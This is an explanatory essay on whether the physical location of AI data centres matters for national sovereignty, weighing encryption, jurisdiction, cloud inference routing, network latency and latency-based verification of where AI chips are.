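# Does the physical location of AI data centres matter for national sovereignty?

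## The argument that location does not matter

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Neither training nor inference has to happen in the country where the model's users live or where its owner has its head office.

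Three countries can have a stake in the same data centre. The host country is where the data centre is located. The user country is where the government, companies or people sending requests to the model are. The home country is where the model's owner or the data centre's operator, the company that runs it, is based. The owner and operator are often different companies, sometimes with different home countries. For example, a hospital in France might send a question to an American company's model running on machines in Sweden. Does it matter to France, Sweden or the United States that the machines are in Sweden?

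Some executives, engineers and lawyers think it is largely a mistake for governments to act as if the location of data centres matters for sovereignty, as many do. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, reports that almost all Western democracies have adopted policies since 2022 to gain more autonomy over computing resources, and that many of these policies aim to bring part of the supply chain onshore.

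### The argument in five steps

The case against caring about location goes roughly like this:

1. The owner of data or of weights can encrypt them, so that people who control the building, the disks or the cables get only scrambled bits.
2. Networks carry a request to a data centre almost anywhere and carry the answer back.
3. Distance adds little delay compared with the time the model takes to start answering.
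4. So people at the site cannot interfere with anything of value, and users cannot tell where the site is.
5. So a data centre can stand wherever power and land are cheap, and choosing the spot is a matter of logistics.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which doesn't quite follow from the steps before it. Encryption stops people at the site from reading the data, but it doesn't stop them from switching the machines off. The argument must also assume that nobody at the site would do that, or that another site would take over if they did.

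Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, comes close to arguing that location does not matter. According to heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, he said at Davos in January 2026 that the site of the data centre was the least important factor, and that encryption and locally held keys can secure sovereignty. In Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, he ranked "firm sovereignty", a company's ability to put its tacit knowledge into models that it controls, above location. This is somewhat different from national sovereignty. A manufacturer in Stuttgart could keep all its know-how in its own model while Germany remained unable to keep the underlying service running in a crisis. Microsoft also gives location more weight in its sales material than Nadella does. In a summary of its digital sovereignty summit, Microsoft (2026) said customers need enforceable boundaries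 around where data is processed, as well as customer-managed encryption and limits on what the operator's staff can access.

*Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?*, by Alderson, makes a fuller case, focused on Britain, that hardly mentions encryption. It argues that distance adds little to the delay users already face, since one of Anthropic's Opus models takes 1.6 to 3.6 seconds to begin answering and the round trip to the American East Coast takes about 80 milliseconds. The paper also argues from ownership. If an American laboratory owns the racks in Slough, it uses them to serve customers worldwide, and Alderson thinks Britain cannot compel it to put British users first merely because the building is in Britain. On this view, a government that wants guaranteed capacity should sign a contract for it, wherever the machines are. Alderson concedes that a country may want to keep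 sensitive health data at home, but regards that as a simple matter of regulation covering a small share of demand.

Step 5 should refer to fast construction instead of cheap power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data centre one year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead its ranking of countries largely because big projects move fastest there, and Germany, with the longest timelines, comes last. The argument survives this correction because construction speed is still a matter of logistics. But politics can affect construction speed, and therefore where companies build. A war that slowed projects in the Emirates by eighteen months would drop the country to fourth place.

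### The earlier quarrel over data

Lawyers and lobbyists had much of this argument a decade ago about ordinary data. In 2013, after revelations of mass government surveillance, politicians in several countries called for laws to keep data on domestic servers, known as data localisation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied in *The False Promise of Data Nationalism* (2013) that such laws would raise costs and hamper trade without making data more secure. Ryan, Falvey and Merchant (2013), in *When the Cloud Goes Local*, an article on Google's research site, went further and warned that localisation could make the internet less secure. ITIF (2019) later added the economic claim that the value of data comes from how people use it, not where they keep it.

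Castro proposed a treaty, a "Geneva Convention on the Status of Data", to set common standards for when governments may access data. He would not have needed one if he thought encryption had already settled the matter.

The legal version of the argument came from Daskal's *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015). Unlike physical property, data does not stay where its owner leaves it. A cloud provider may move a file for maintenance, copy it, or split it across countries, and an email between two Americans may pass through France without either knowing. Daskal argued that if users neither choose nor know where their data is, its location is an arbitrary basis for deciding whose rules apply to them. Eichensehr wrote in *Data Extraterritoriality* that data may be anywhere, parts of it may be nearly everywhere, and access to it does not depend on physical proximity.

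Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Against Data Exceptionalism* that data's mobility alone cannot make territory irrelevant, because money also crosses the world in an instant and courts have little trouble deciding where it is.

The test case of those years was a US warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. According to Daskal, the Justice Department argued that the place of storage did not matter because American courts had jurisdiction over Microsoft, and that any other rule would make outcomes depend on a company's arbitrary storage choices. Microsoft replied that its choices were not arbitrary, since it kept each account near its user to reduce delay. In the mid-2010s, then, Microsoft was defending the importance of location, the factor that its chief executive put last in 2026.

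The trade argument from the older debate probably applies to AI too, but the mobility argument applies less well. An email can stay encrypted on a disk for years and still serve its purpose, whereas a prompt is useless until a chip processes it. An AI developer also has more at risk at the data centre than an email company had, because a thief who copies the model's weights has the product itself.

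### When the law follows the company

The Justice Department's position in the Microsoft case contains a separate argument that location is irrelevant: a government can give orders to a company based in its territory about machines anywhere. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made this US law by requiring service providers to disclose data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it, as a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center explains. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) pairs the Act with China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

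People often conflate the argument from encryption with the argument from ownership, and Alderson moves from delay to ownership within a page. The encryption and ownership arguments are nearly opposites, because encryption would make location irrelevant by preventing anyone at the site from interfering, while ownership would make it irrelevant by allowing someone far away to interfere.

If only the customer holds the keys and nobody else ever sees the data in readable form, an order served on the provider yields only encrypted data, and the argument from ownership fails for secrets. If the provider can read the data, encryption protects against burglars and cable-tappers but not against the provider's home government. The arguments from encryption and ownership are compatible in one arrangement, where the provider holds the keys and keeps them away from the site. The host country then cannot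 read the data, but the provider's home country can demand all of it. Location would matter little for secrecy in that case, but the user country would have to worry about the provider's nationality instead.

The claim that location is irrelevant favours some countries over others. Daskal, often cited for the view that data has no natural territory, also warned against governments compelling data from anywhere in the world without regard to other sovereigns. Daskal's later article *Borders and Bits* describes how this leads to powerful states making rules for everyone, while the multinational companies that manage the data increasingly determine whose rules apply.

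### Who disagrees

The objectors approach the question from different perspectives. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) takes the perspective of the United States, as a home country, and treats siting as a strategic choice. Its concerns about foreign hosts include theft of weights, local laws that compel disclosure, physical attack, and growing dependence that gives the host leverage over American decisions. Brookings asks which machines and which work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It doesn't conclude that frontier AI must stay at home.

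Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can regulate computers more easily when they are on its own soil. Laws about computers abroad are hard to enforce, and other states may contest them. A host state can, for instance, require legal checks at the point where data and algorithms arrive at the data centre. Parliament can likewise pass laws that bind a company with a building in Slough, although Alderson claims that Britain cannot compel an operator there. Whether the company would comply, withdraw or wipe the servers depends on bargaining strength, and Alderson's claim is better read as a prediction about that.

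Cruzes (2026), who works at the network-equipment company Ciena but writes in a personal capacity, makes the engineering objection in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*. The paper separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out). Cruzes argues that discussing only data and law assumes an unlimited supply of interchangeable infrastructure, when few sites have the power, cooling and fibre that AI needs.

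Cruzes rates training the least portable kind of AI work, while Brookings describes training runs as far less dependent on location than inference. These claims are compatible if Brookings is describing the choice of a site and Cruzes the difficulty of moving afterwards. Training does not need users nearby, so a developer can choose among distant sites. But thousands of chips have to work in sync, so the work is hard to move once the developer has built the cluster. Step 5 of the argument covers only the initial choice of site.

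### One prompt, there and back

Suppose the French hospital sends a single request to its American provider, which receives traffic in Paris and has spare chips near Stockholm.

1. On the hospital's computer the prompt is readable. The application encrypts it for the journey, so a telephone company or someone tapping a cable can see that the hospital is contacting the provider, and when, but cannot read the words.
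2. In Paris the provider's server decrypts the prompt, checks the account and decides where to send the work. The provider's software can read everything at this point. Some processing may happen at a separately chosen place: Anthropic's *Data residency* page explains that image conversion and code execution take place in the region where the customer's workspace stores its data, under a different setting from the one that governs the model.
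3. Between Paris and Stockholm the prompt is encrypted again. On Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, prompts and answers may leave the region where the request began, and they travel encrypted over Amazon's own network.
4. In Stockholm a server decrypts the prompt so that the chips can compute on it. The weights are in the chips' memory in usable form too. Encryption of stored data and of data on the wire both end here. Unless the operator uses a secure enclave (a part of the processor that keeps data encrypted outside the chip and shuts out the machine's own administrator), someone with enough control over that server could read the prompt, the answer or the weights.
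5. The answer goes back by the same road. A copy of the conversation may stay in storage, encrypted, with the keys usually in the provider's hands and sometimes in the customer's.

Step 1 of the argument from encryption is therefore true for most of the data's journey, but not, by default, while the data is being processed.

A promise to keep data in a country also means little unless it specifies whether it covers storage, processing or both. OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes storage in a chosen country from inference residency, under which the chips that run the model must also be in the region. If a customer has only the storage promise, its files may be stored at home but processed abroad. Even when the model runs only in the chosen country, data may still leave it. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that when Anthropic's model, Claude,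 works with a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive, that service processes the data on its own machines, which may be in another country.

### Copies, regions and routing

Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions, each a linked cluster near a city, and a provider can place copies of the same model weights in many of them. Software then sends each request to a region according to traffic and spare capacity. AWS offers customers three options: a single region, for strict compliance; any region within a geography such as the EU; or any region in the world, for the most throughput at the lowest cost. A customer who chooses the second option has to allow every region in the set. In AWS's example, a request from Northern Virginia may run in any of three American regions, and if the customer's security policy blocks one of them, requests routed there fail.

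Anthropic's equivalent for direct customers is a setting called inference_geo. The default, "global", lets the model run in any available geography, and "us" keeps it in the United States for 10% more than the standard price. A separate storage setting has "us" as its only option. So if the French hospital buys directly from Anthropic, it can pay extra to keep its prompts in the United States but cannot keep them in Europe. The French developer Mistral offers a choice between the European Union and the United States, also at a 10% surcharge, according to its *Regional inference*.

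Europeans who want Claude to run in Europe go through a cloud reseller, but not every reseller has offered that option. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Microsoft's Foundry still lacked it, though Anthropic listed it as "Coming 2026". An IT architect at an outpatient cancer care organisation had asked publicly whether Foundry would guarantee inference within the EU, a key compliance requirement for the organisation, and had received no answer.

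These arrangements partly support the argument that location does not matter. Providers route work globally by default, which they probably wouldn't do if location affected the quality of the product. A 10% surcharge suggests that confining the work geographically is only a minor inconvenience, though this is a price, and the underlying cost could be higher or lower. Copies in many regions also help answer the objection that machines can be switched off, since the other sites keep running if one is lost.

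They also create two difficulties for it. Each additional copy of the weights is another that someone could steal, and users mostly have to trust the provider about where their requests are routed. Anthropic's system returns a field with each answer that states where the model ran, but this is the provider's own report.

### Four abilities

"Sovereignty" is too vague a word to test these claims against. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) sort its uses in AI policy into four categories from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. They worry that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models based on their own definitions of the word. Stanford HAI's survey of such products, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty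 Offerings*, found that they provide more domestic control in some respects but often change the form of a buyer's dependence.

Krasner's categories describe kinds of authority. For deciding where to put a data centre, it is easier to ask what a country can do, and four abilities cover most of what people seem to mean by sovereignty. The first is keeping secrets, so that foreigners do not read its citizens' prompts or copy its companies' model weights. The second is keeping the service running when a supplier, a foreign government or an enemy wants it stopped. The third is setting and enforcing rules for what the systems its people use must and must not do. The fourth is bargaining, which requires having something that others want and could lose.

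The same decision can gain a country one of these and lose it another. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba. Huynh argues that this gives Malaysia an alternative if either superpower threatens to cut off access, but also exposes data on Malaysian soil to the laws of both. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four tiers of strictness. It would in effect bar non-European providers from sensitive work, but for less sensitive work it would mainly require that data stay in Europe, because no European company can yet supply the whole market. India's experience shows that making a rule does not ensure compliance. In February 2026 it required large platforms to use automated tools against unlawful material, but within months the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements leading to such material. India had the authority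 to forbid the material but relied on Meta's systems to catch it.

The argument from encryption concerns secrecy. On its own it does not cover rules or bargaining, and for continuity it relies solely on another copy running elsewhere.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Hawkins and colleagues tried to count which countries have sovereignty over AI computing, and found that the answer depends on which of three levels is considered: whether the machines are in the country, whether domestic companies own the data centres, or whether domestic companies sell the chips. Their data cover nine large public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market.

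Thirty-three countries have cloud regions with AI chips on their territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the study's finding that 132 of 225 cloud regions have such chips. Of these 132, 26 are in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the EU and the rest in other countries. Twenty-four of the 33 countries host chips suited to training, while the other nine have only chips suited to inference. Brazil is the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

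Sorting AI chips by the provider's nationality rather than by location shortens the list of countries to the United States, China and a handful in Europe. Most countries that host AI chips therefore host them for foreign providers, as the argument from ownership describes.

The study found that most of the chips come from a single American company, Nvidia. Most of those are made in Taiwan. Only the United States, or perhaps China, could insist on domestic chips as well. Chinese cloud companies are investing in their own accelerators.

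The census counts every region equally, whether it holds a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and leaves out private clusters and small local providers, so its counts can mislead. In the same team's 2023 census, described by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22. But eight of the American regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, and none of the Chinese regions did. Most of China's regions ran on a chip from 2017.

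For Hawkins and colleagues, the relevant level depends on what a government fears, so they do not single one out. Different parties fear different things, and a measure against one threat may be useless against another. For example, a developer wants to hide its weights from people at the site, while a user wants to hide prompts from several parties, including the developer.

| Who is afraid | Of whom | Of what | Ability at stake |
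|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The host country, and anyone who can get into the building | Theft of the weights, orders under local law, seizure | Keeping secrets, keeping the service running |
| The developer's home country | The host country and the host's enemies | Dependence on machines abroad, attack on them | Bargaining, keeping the service running |
| The user | The provider | Staff or software that read or keep prompts | Keeping secrets |
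| The user, when the machines stand in a third country | The host country | Access to prompts at the site | Keeping secrets |
| The user country | The provider's home government | Orders to hand over data or stop the service, rules made abroad | All four |

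## How much delay distance adds

Step 3 of the argument, that distance adds little delay compared with the time the model takes to start answering, is the easiest to check. Physics sets a minimum for the delay, and cloud companies publish measurements that show how much actual network delays exceed it.

### London to Abu Dhabi

Light in glass fibre covers about 204,000 km a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A request has to reach the data centre and the answer has to come back, so the shortest possible round-trip time is

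round-trip time = 2 × distance × route factor ÷ 204,000 km per second

The route factor is the length of the cable path divided by the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, so a direct cable has a route factor of 1. London and Abu Dhabi are about 5,500 km apart. Light travels through fibre at about 204,000 km per second, so a round trip on a direct cable would take 2 × 5,500 ÷ 204,000 seconds, or 54 milliseconds. With a route factor of 1.5, it would take 81 milliseconds.

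For a long route, it is realistic to assume that data travels 1.5 times the direct distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a packet sent from Moscow to New York. It might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km.

Some routes are slower for their distance than others. Microsoft publishes the median round-trip time between its cloud regions, and in June 2025 the trip between UK South, in or near London, and UAE Central, in or near Abu Dhabi, took 118 milliseconds. That is about 2.2 times the physical minimum, though network equipment along the way accounts for part of the excess. The trip from UK South to East US, in Virginia, took 78 milliseconds, although Virginia is slightly farther from London than Abu Dhabi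 is. Cables cross the Atlantic fairly directly, while traffic to the Gulf has to go around or across several countries, and a cable cut can make the detour longer.

Two sites in the same country can have very different delays to the same destination. Microsoft's UK South and UK West regions are only 7 milliseconds apart, but the round trip to its Israeli region took 65 milliseconds from UK South and 211 from UK West. On those figures, a packet from UK West would have arrived much sooner by going through UK South first.

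No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the physical minimum delay is never more than about 200 milliseconds. Delays on real networks can be longer, such as the 393 milliseconds between South Africa North and New Zealand North, one of the slowest pairs in Microsoft's tables.

### First contact and busy hours

The first request to a distant server takes more than one round trip. The user's computer looks up the server's address, usually from a machine nearby. It then opens a connection (one round trip), agrees on encryption keys (one more under the current standard, two under the older one) and sends the request (another). At 118 milliseconds per round trip, a user in London would wait about 354 milliseconds for a server in Abu Dhabi under the current standard, not counting the model's processing time. Later requests can reuse the connection and take only one round trip.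 A newer protocol, QUIC, combines opening the connection and agreeing on keys into one round trip.

Providers avoid most of this delay by accepting the connection close to the user. The French hospital sets up its connection with the provider's server in Paris, which takes a few milliseconds. The provider can keep a connection from Paris to Stockholm permanently open, so a request needs only one round trip between the two cities. A round trip between Microsoft's France Central and Sweden Central regions took about 42 milliseconds.

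Congestion is harder to avoid. Shanghai and Seoul are less than 900 km apart, so the physical minimum delay is about 9 milliseconds. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, measured 82 milliseconds from a machine in Shanghai to Microsoft's region in Korea and 356 milliseconds to Google's region in Seoul, though at times the two delays were similar. Delays from Shanghai to Google's regions in Europe, South Asia, South America and Australia rose and fell in the same pattern, which suggests that the congestion was on the Chinese side, during the busiest hours there. The choice of network could therefore affect a Shanghai user's delay far more than the choice of city.

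### The model's own time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. The wait before the first token appears, known as the time to first token, includes the network round trip, any time in a queue, and prefill.

Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026) gives a typical breakdown of a 350-millisecond wait: 120 milliseconds in the queue, 10 to convert the text into tokens, 180 for prefill and 40 on the network. Large models often take longer. Alderson's figure for one of Anthropic's Opus models was 1.6 to 3.6 seconds, so a move from London to Abu Dhabi would lengthen the wait by 3% to 7%.

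The effect on the whole answer is smaller. The time until the answer is complete is roughly

time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per later token

Distance adds delay only once per answer, because a longer line makes all the tokens arrive later without widening the gaps between them. Cisco lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 23 to 25 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 12 seconds after the first token, and the 118 milliseconds added by distance would be about 1% of that.

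Distance adds little delay only if one site runs the whole model. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) studies PETALS, a system that splits a model's layers among small servers spread over the internet. Every token has to pass through every server in the chain, and it returns to the user's computer between servers. In the paper's formula, the round-trip times add up along the chain, and the total delay recurs for each token. With three servers, each with a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds, network delay would add two minutes to a 500-token answer. Countries can easily share a distant data centre, but pooling small, scattered machines to act as one large data centre would be much harder.

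### A busy data centre nearby, an idle one far away

Queueing time varies more than any other delay in Cisco's breakdown. It is 5 to 20 milliseconds when a service is lightly loaded and 50 to more than 300 when it is busy. A distant data centre will answer sooner than a near one whenever the queueing time saved is longer than the extra round-trip time. Suppose the queue is 300 milliseconds in London and 20 in Abu Dhabi. Sending the request to Abu Dhabi saves 280 milliseconds of queueing and adds 118 milliseconds of network delay, so the answer starts 162 milliseconds sooner.

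In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) found this happening on Amazon's cloud. They sent prompts from seven of Amazon's regions to a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, in six regions, and measured how long the first token took to arrive. They kept the prompts under ten tokens so that prefill would take almost no time. They repeated each measurement 40 times every 15 minutes for three days in August 2025 and another three in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 timings.

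The median wait mostly increased with distance, but the 95th-percentile wait (the time that only one request in twenty exceeds) did not. It was much longer for models in London, Northern Virginia and Oregon than for models elsewhere, even for users in the same region. Requests that started in any of those three places had the shortest 95th-percentile wait when they went to another continent. For users in London, for example, a model in Mumbai was slower than one in London on a typical request, but its waits varied much less, and in some hours they were shorter on the slower requests.

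Martin and Dogar could not see inside Amazon's service, so queueing is an inference. It is a good one, because in the 2026 round the time taken to open a connection stayed stable while the wait for a first token varied. They tested a small, old model, which may not be typical. Even at London's daytime peak, the median request was still faster when served locally, so a distant site is useful mainly as overflow when the local one is unusually slow.

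Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) built *SkyLB*, also known as SkyWalker, for that purpose. They point out that operators of ordinary websites had good reason to keep traffic local, because a web server may need only tens of milliseconds to handle a request, while the trip between cloud regions can take up to 200 milliseconds. A language model often needs seconds or tens of seconds, so the same trip is a small part of the total.

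The delay from distance can be a significant part of the wait for the first token. In the SkyLB paper's example, Nvidia's L4, a modest data-centre chip, takes about 300 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Adding 200 milliseconds would lengthen that by two-thirds. SkyLB therefore sends each request to a load balancer (a program that shares out work) in the user's own region, which forwards it to another region only when the local machines are full. Where possible, the load balancers also send related requests to the same machine, so that it can reuse work it has already done on a shared prompt.

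The saving comes from time zones. In a log of real chatbot conversations, load varied over the day by a factor of 2.9 to 32.6 within individual regions, but by a factor of only 1.3 across five regions combined. Xia and colleagues calculated that reserving enough chips for the global peak, instead of for each region's own peak, would cut the cost by 40.5%. Their working system saved 25%.

A rule that keeps inference in one country prevents this saving, because the country needs enough chips for its own busiest hour, and they then sit partly idle at night. The 10% surcharge for regional inference may partly cover this idle capacity. The expense of keeping inference in the country can therefore outweigh the benefit of a shorter delay.

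Martin and Dogar's system, WANSpec, is designed to use idle machines elsewhere for part of an answer. It builds on speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. WANSpec runs the drafting model in a second data centre, where it works ahead while the large model is busy, so much of the network delay overlaps with time the large model needs anyway. After a wrong guess, the two sites need a full round trip to resynchronise, and the main site does its own drafting in the meantime. Between sites on the American east coast, WANSpec moved half of the drafting elsewhere and still finished slightly sooner than ordinary speculative decoding, though the benefit shrinks as the distance grows.

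### Which work can wait

Distance from users affects training least, because no user is waiting for a response. The developer can be on another continent and copy out the finished weights. Distance affects batch work, such as summarising a million documents overnight, only slightly more, because the requests can run in parallel and their network delays overlap instead of adding up.

A chatbot needs to start replying within a second or two, and the model's computation takes up most of that time. Cisco, which sells network equipment, concedes that network delay is "largely irrelevant" to inference today.

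Delay matters more in live speech. People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between speakers, and to seem natural, a spoken assistant has to recognise the words, run the model and produce sound within that gap. Most systems would struggle to do this even with no network delay, so their designers have a reason to save every 50 milliseconds they can.

In automated trading, any reduction in delay can matter because the faster firm takes the trade. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond, so the fastest traders rent space in the exchange's own building. Large language models are much too slow for that kind of trading. A firm that uses one to read the news faster than its rivals might still want the model close to the exchange, but cutting a second from the model's processing time would help more than moving the machines.

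Robots need faster responses for some tasks than for others. *TimelyLLM* (Ling, Chen and Zhong, 2024) sets a deadline of one second for ordinary tasks, such as planning how to carry out a user's instruction, because user research suggests that people dislike longer waits. For emergencies, such as a person walking quickly towards the robot, it sets a deadline of 200 milliseconds, based on earlier work on how quickly a drone flying at 2 metres a second must react to avoid obstacles.

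Their timings show that running the model leaves little of the second deadline for the network. An 8-billion-parameter model on a powerful desktop graphics card took 328 milliseconds to produce its first token from a prompt of 2,884 tokens, and about 22 milliseconds for each token after that. The first token alone took longer than the emergency deadline allows, before adding any network delay. Storing the processed form of the fixed parts of the prompt would reduce this time, and newer chips are faster. Ordinary tasks allow more time, because a drone may need several seconds to carry out a command that the model generated in less than one. TimelyLLM uses those seconds to serve other robots, and they could also cover the delay of a long network round trip.

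The emergency case is much harder at higher speeds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 1.6 metres in 80 milliseconds. At 2 metres a second, it travels 0.4 metres within the 200-millisecond deadline. Reacting within the same 0.4 metres at 20 metres a second would leave 20 milliseconds for the camera, the network and the model together. No distant data centre can meet that deadline, and a domestic one probably can't either.

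Military uses of AI also differ in how much delay they can tolerate. An analyst who uses a model to search satellite images or compare plans can wait seconds or minutes, so delay is no reason to run the model near the front. Steering a weapon in the last moments before impact leaves no time to send data to a data centre and wait for a reply.

### The drone that loses its link

A nearby data centre can shorten the delay in controlling a military drone, but it can't prevent disconnection. People who cite drones as a reason to keep AI computing close by often confuse the two problems. If an enemy jams the radio link, the drone receives nothing, whether the data centre is 50 km away or 5,000. It then needs an onboard computer that can finish the task or bring it home.

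The same goes for a factory robot when the factory's internet connection fails, or a hospital after a storm has brought down the line. Moving the data centre from Stockholm to Paris would save the French hospital about 40 milliseconds per request. The move would also remove some ways for the connection to fail, since there would be less cable to break and one fewer country on the route. But if the hospital itself were cut off, only a machine inside it would keep working.

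### Will faster chips bring distance back?

Cisco's main claim is that the network's share of the total time will grow as chips generate tokens faster and as agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task) become common. Cisco concludes that inference will need to move closer to users.

Network delay makes up a larger share of a task's time as models get faster. An agent that makes 50 calls one after another, each with an 80-millisecond round trip, spends 4 seconds on the network. If the model needs 3 seconds for each call, it takes two and a half minutes in total, and the network adds less than 3%, which users are unlikely to notice. If faster chips cut each call to 0.2 seconds, the model's total falls to 10 seconds, and the network adds 40%.

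Cisco calculated the network delay for an example AI agent that makes 100 calls to a model, with 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, which adds 10 seconds in total. On most current hardware, this was 10% or less of the time spent on inference. On the fastest hardware, it was between 25% and 45% of inference time, or between a fifth and a third of the total wait. At 45%, the model would take about 0.22 seconds to finish each call.

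Few large models are that fast yet. The fastest speed on Cisco's list, 0.06 milliseconds per token, is for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on specialised hardware. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120B, reaches 0.47 milliseconds, which would produce 500 tokens in about a quarter of a second. At that speed, the round trip from London to Abu Dhabi would equal half the generation time, up from 1%. However, developers may well use much of the added speed for longer reasoning, which tends to improve answers. The time per call would then fall more slowly than the time per token.

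The conclusion that inference must move towards the user is weaker, because the agent can run near the model instead. If the agent's program runs in the same data centre as the model, its 50 calls cross a few metres of cable, and only the user's instruction and the final result travel between the user and the data centre. Repeated long-distance trips remain when the agent depends on something that has to stay with the user. An agent in Stockholm that looks up 50 records in the French hospital's database, each lookup depending on the last, would spend about 2 seconds on the network. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop sends each call to the model across the network, but between calls it often runs tests that take longer than the trip.

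Network companies have a commercial interest in this forecast. Cisco tells telecommunications firms in its paper that low-delay inference is "an opportunity that should not be missed". The forecast could still be right for some products, particularly spoken assistants and agents that work with local data. Tens of milliseconds would then matter for those products, but limiting delay is a much weaker requirement than keeping the machines in the user's country.

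### A radius instead of a border

A limit on delay also limits distance. At a route factor of 1.5, each millisecond of round-trip time allows 68 km. The delays in this table are rough judgements of how much each kind of work can tolerate, and the distances are calculated from them.

| Work | Network delay it can bear, per round trip | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training, overnight batches | Seconds or more | Anywhere |
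| Chat | 200 milliseconds | 13,600 km |
| Live speech | 50 milliseconds | 3,400 km |
| Agent making 50 calls in sequence, with one second to spare | 20 milliseconds | 1,360 km |
| The fastest trading | Microseconds | The exchange's own building |
| Avoiding obstacles at 20 metres a second | Almost none | On board |

London, Frankfurt, Milan and Madrid are all within 1,360 km of Paris. Microsoft's tables put the delay from its France Central region at 11 milliseconds to UK South, 12 to Germany West Central and 15 to France South. A user in Paris who cared only about delay would therefore choose either foreign region over France South. National borders are an even poorer guide to delay in a large country. The delay between Microsoft's East US and West US regions is 70 to 74 milliseconds, nearly as long as between East US and UK South.

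Delay is a stronger argument for a domestic data centre when a country is far from those abroad. In Microsoft's tables, the Brazil South region is about 118 milliseconds from East US, and South Africa North is about 153 milliseconds from France South, the closest European region. An agent that made 50 calls from South Africa to France would spend more than 7 seconds on network delay. But a data centre in South Africa would also reduce delay for much of southern Africa, so neighbouring countries would not each need their own.

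Network delay can be long even between nearby places, as with the 356 milliseconds from Shanghai to Google's region in Seoul. A new data centre also helps some nearby countries more than others. After Microsoft and Amazon opened data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2019, *Benchmarking latencies of new Azure and AWS regions in Middle East* (2019), a report by the measurement company Speedchecker, compared the delay from 13 Middle Eastern countries to these data centres with the delay to European ones, and sorted the countries into winners and losers. A government that wants low delay for its citizens might gain more from a direct cable to a neighbouring country, or from an agreement between networks to exchange traffic locally, than from a new data centre.

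### Using delay to find a chip

Outsiders can use the same physics to check where a machine is. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the machine is close. This counts against step 4 of the argument, that users cannot tell where the site is.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip is answering, and sends it back. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of light in fibre, which IAPS rounds to 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This maximum distance defines a circle around the landmark. When several landmarks run the check, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

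The bound on the chip's distance is loose because every detour and delay enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't show whether it is near or far. IAPS estimates the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) showed that how precisely a machine can be located depends heavily on the landmarks used. They tested a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, and got usable timings from 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For another machine, they used 169 public measurement probes. The nearest had a round-trip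 time of 0.79 milliseconds, which gave a circle with a radius of 79 km. Together, the probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all eleven false locations. Alpay and Alpay discarded one probe because its round-trip time was impossibly short for its registered distance, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location.

They did this as ordinary customers, without help from the cloud company or the chip's maker. To detect whether a provider had another machine answer the challenge, they fingerprinted the chip using tiny differences in how long each of its parts takes to reach memory. The fingerprints distinguished two chips perfectly, but the chips were different products. For the harder task of distinguishing two chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research.

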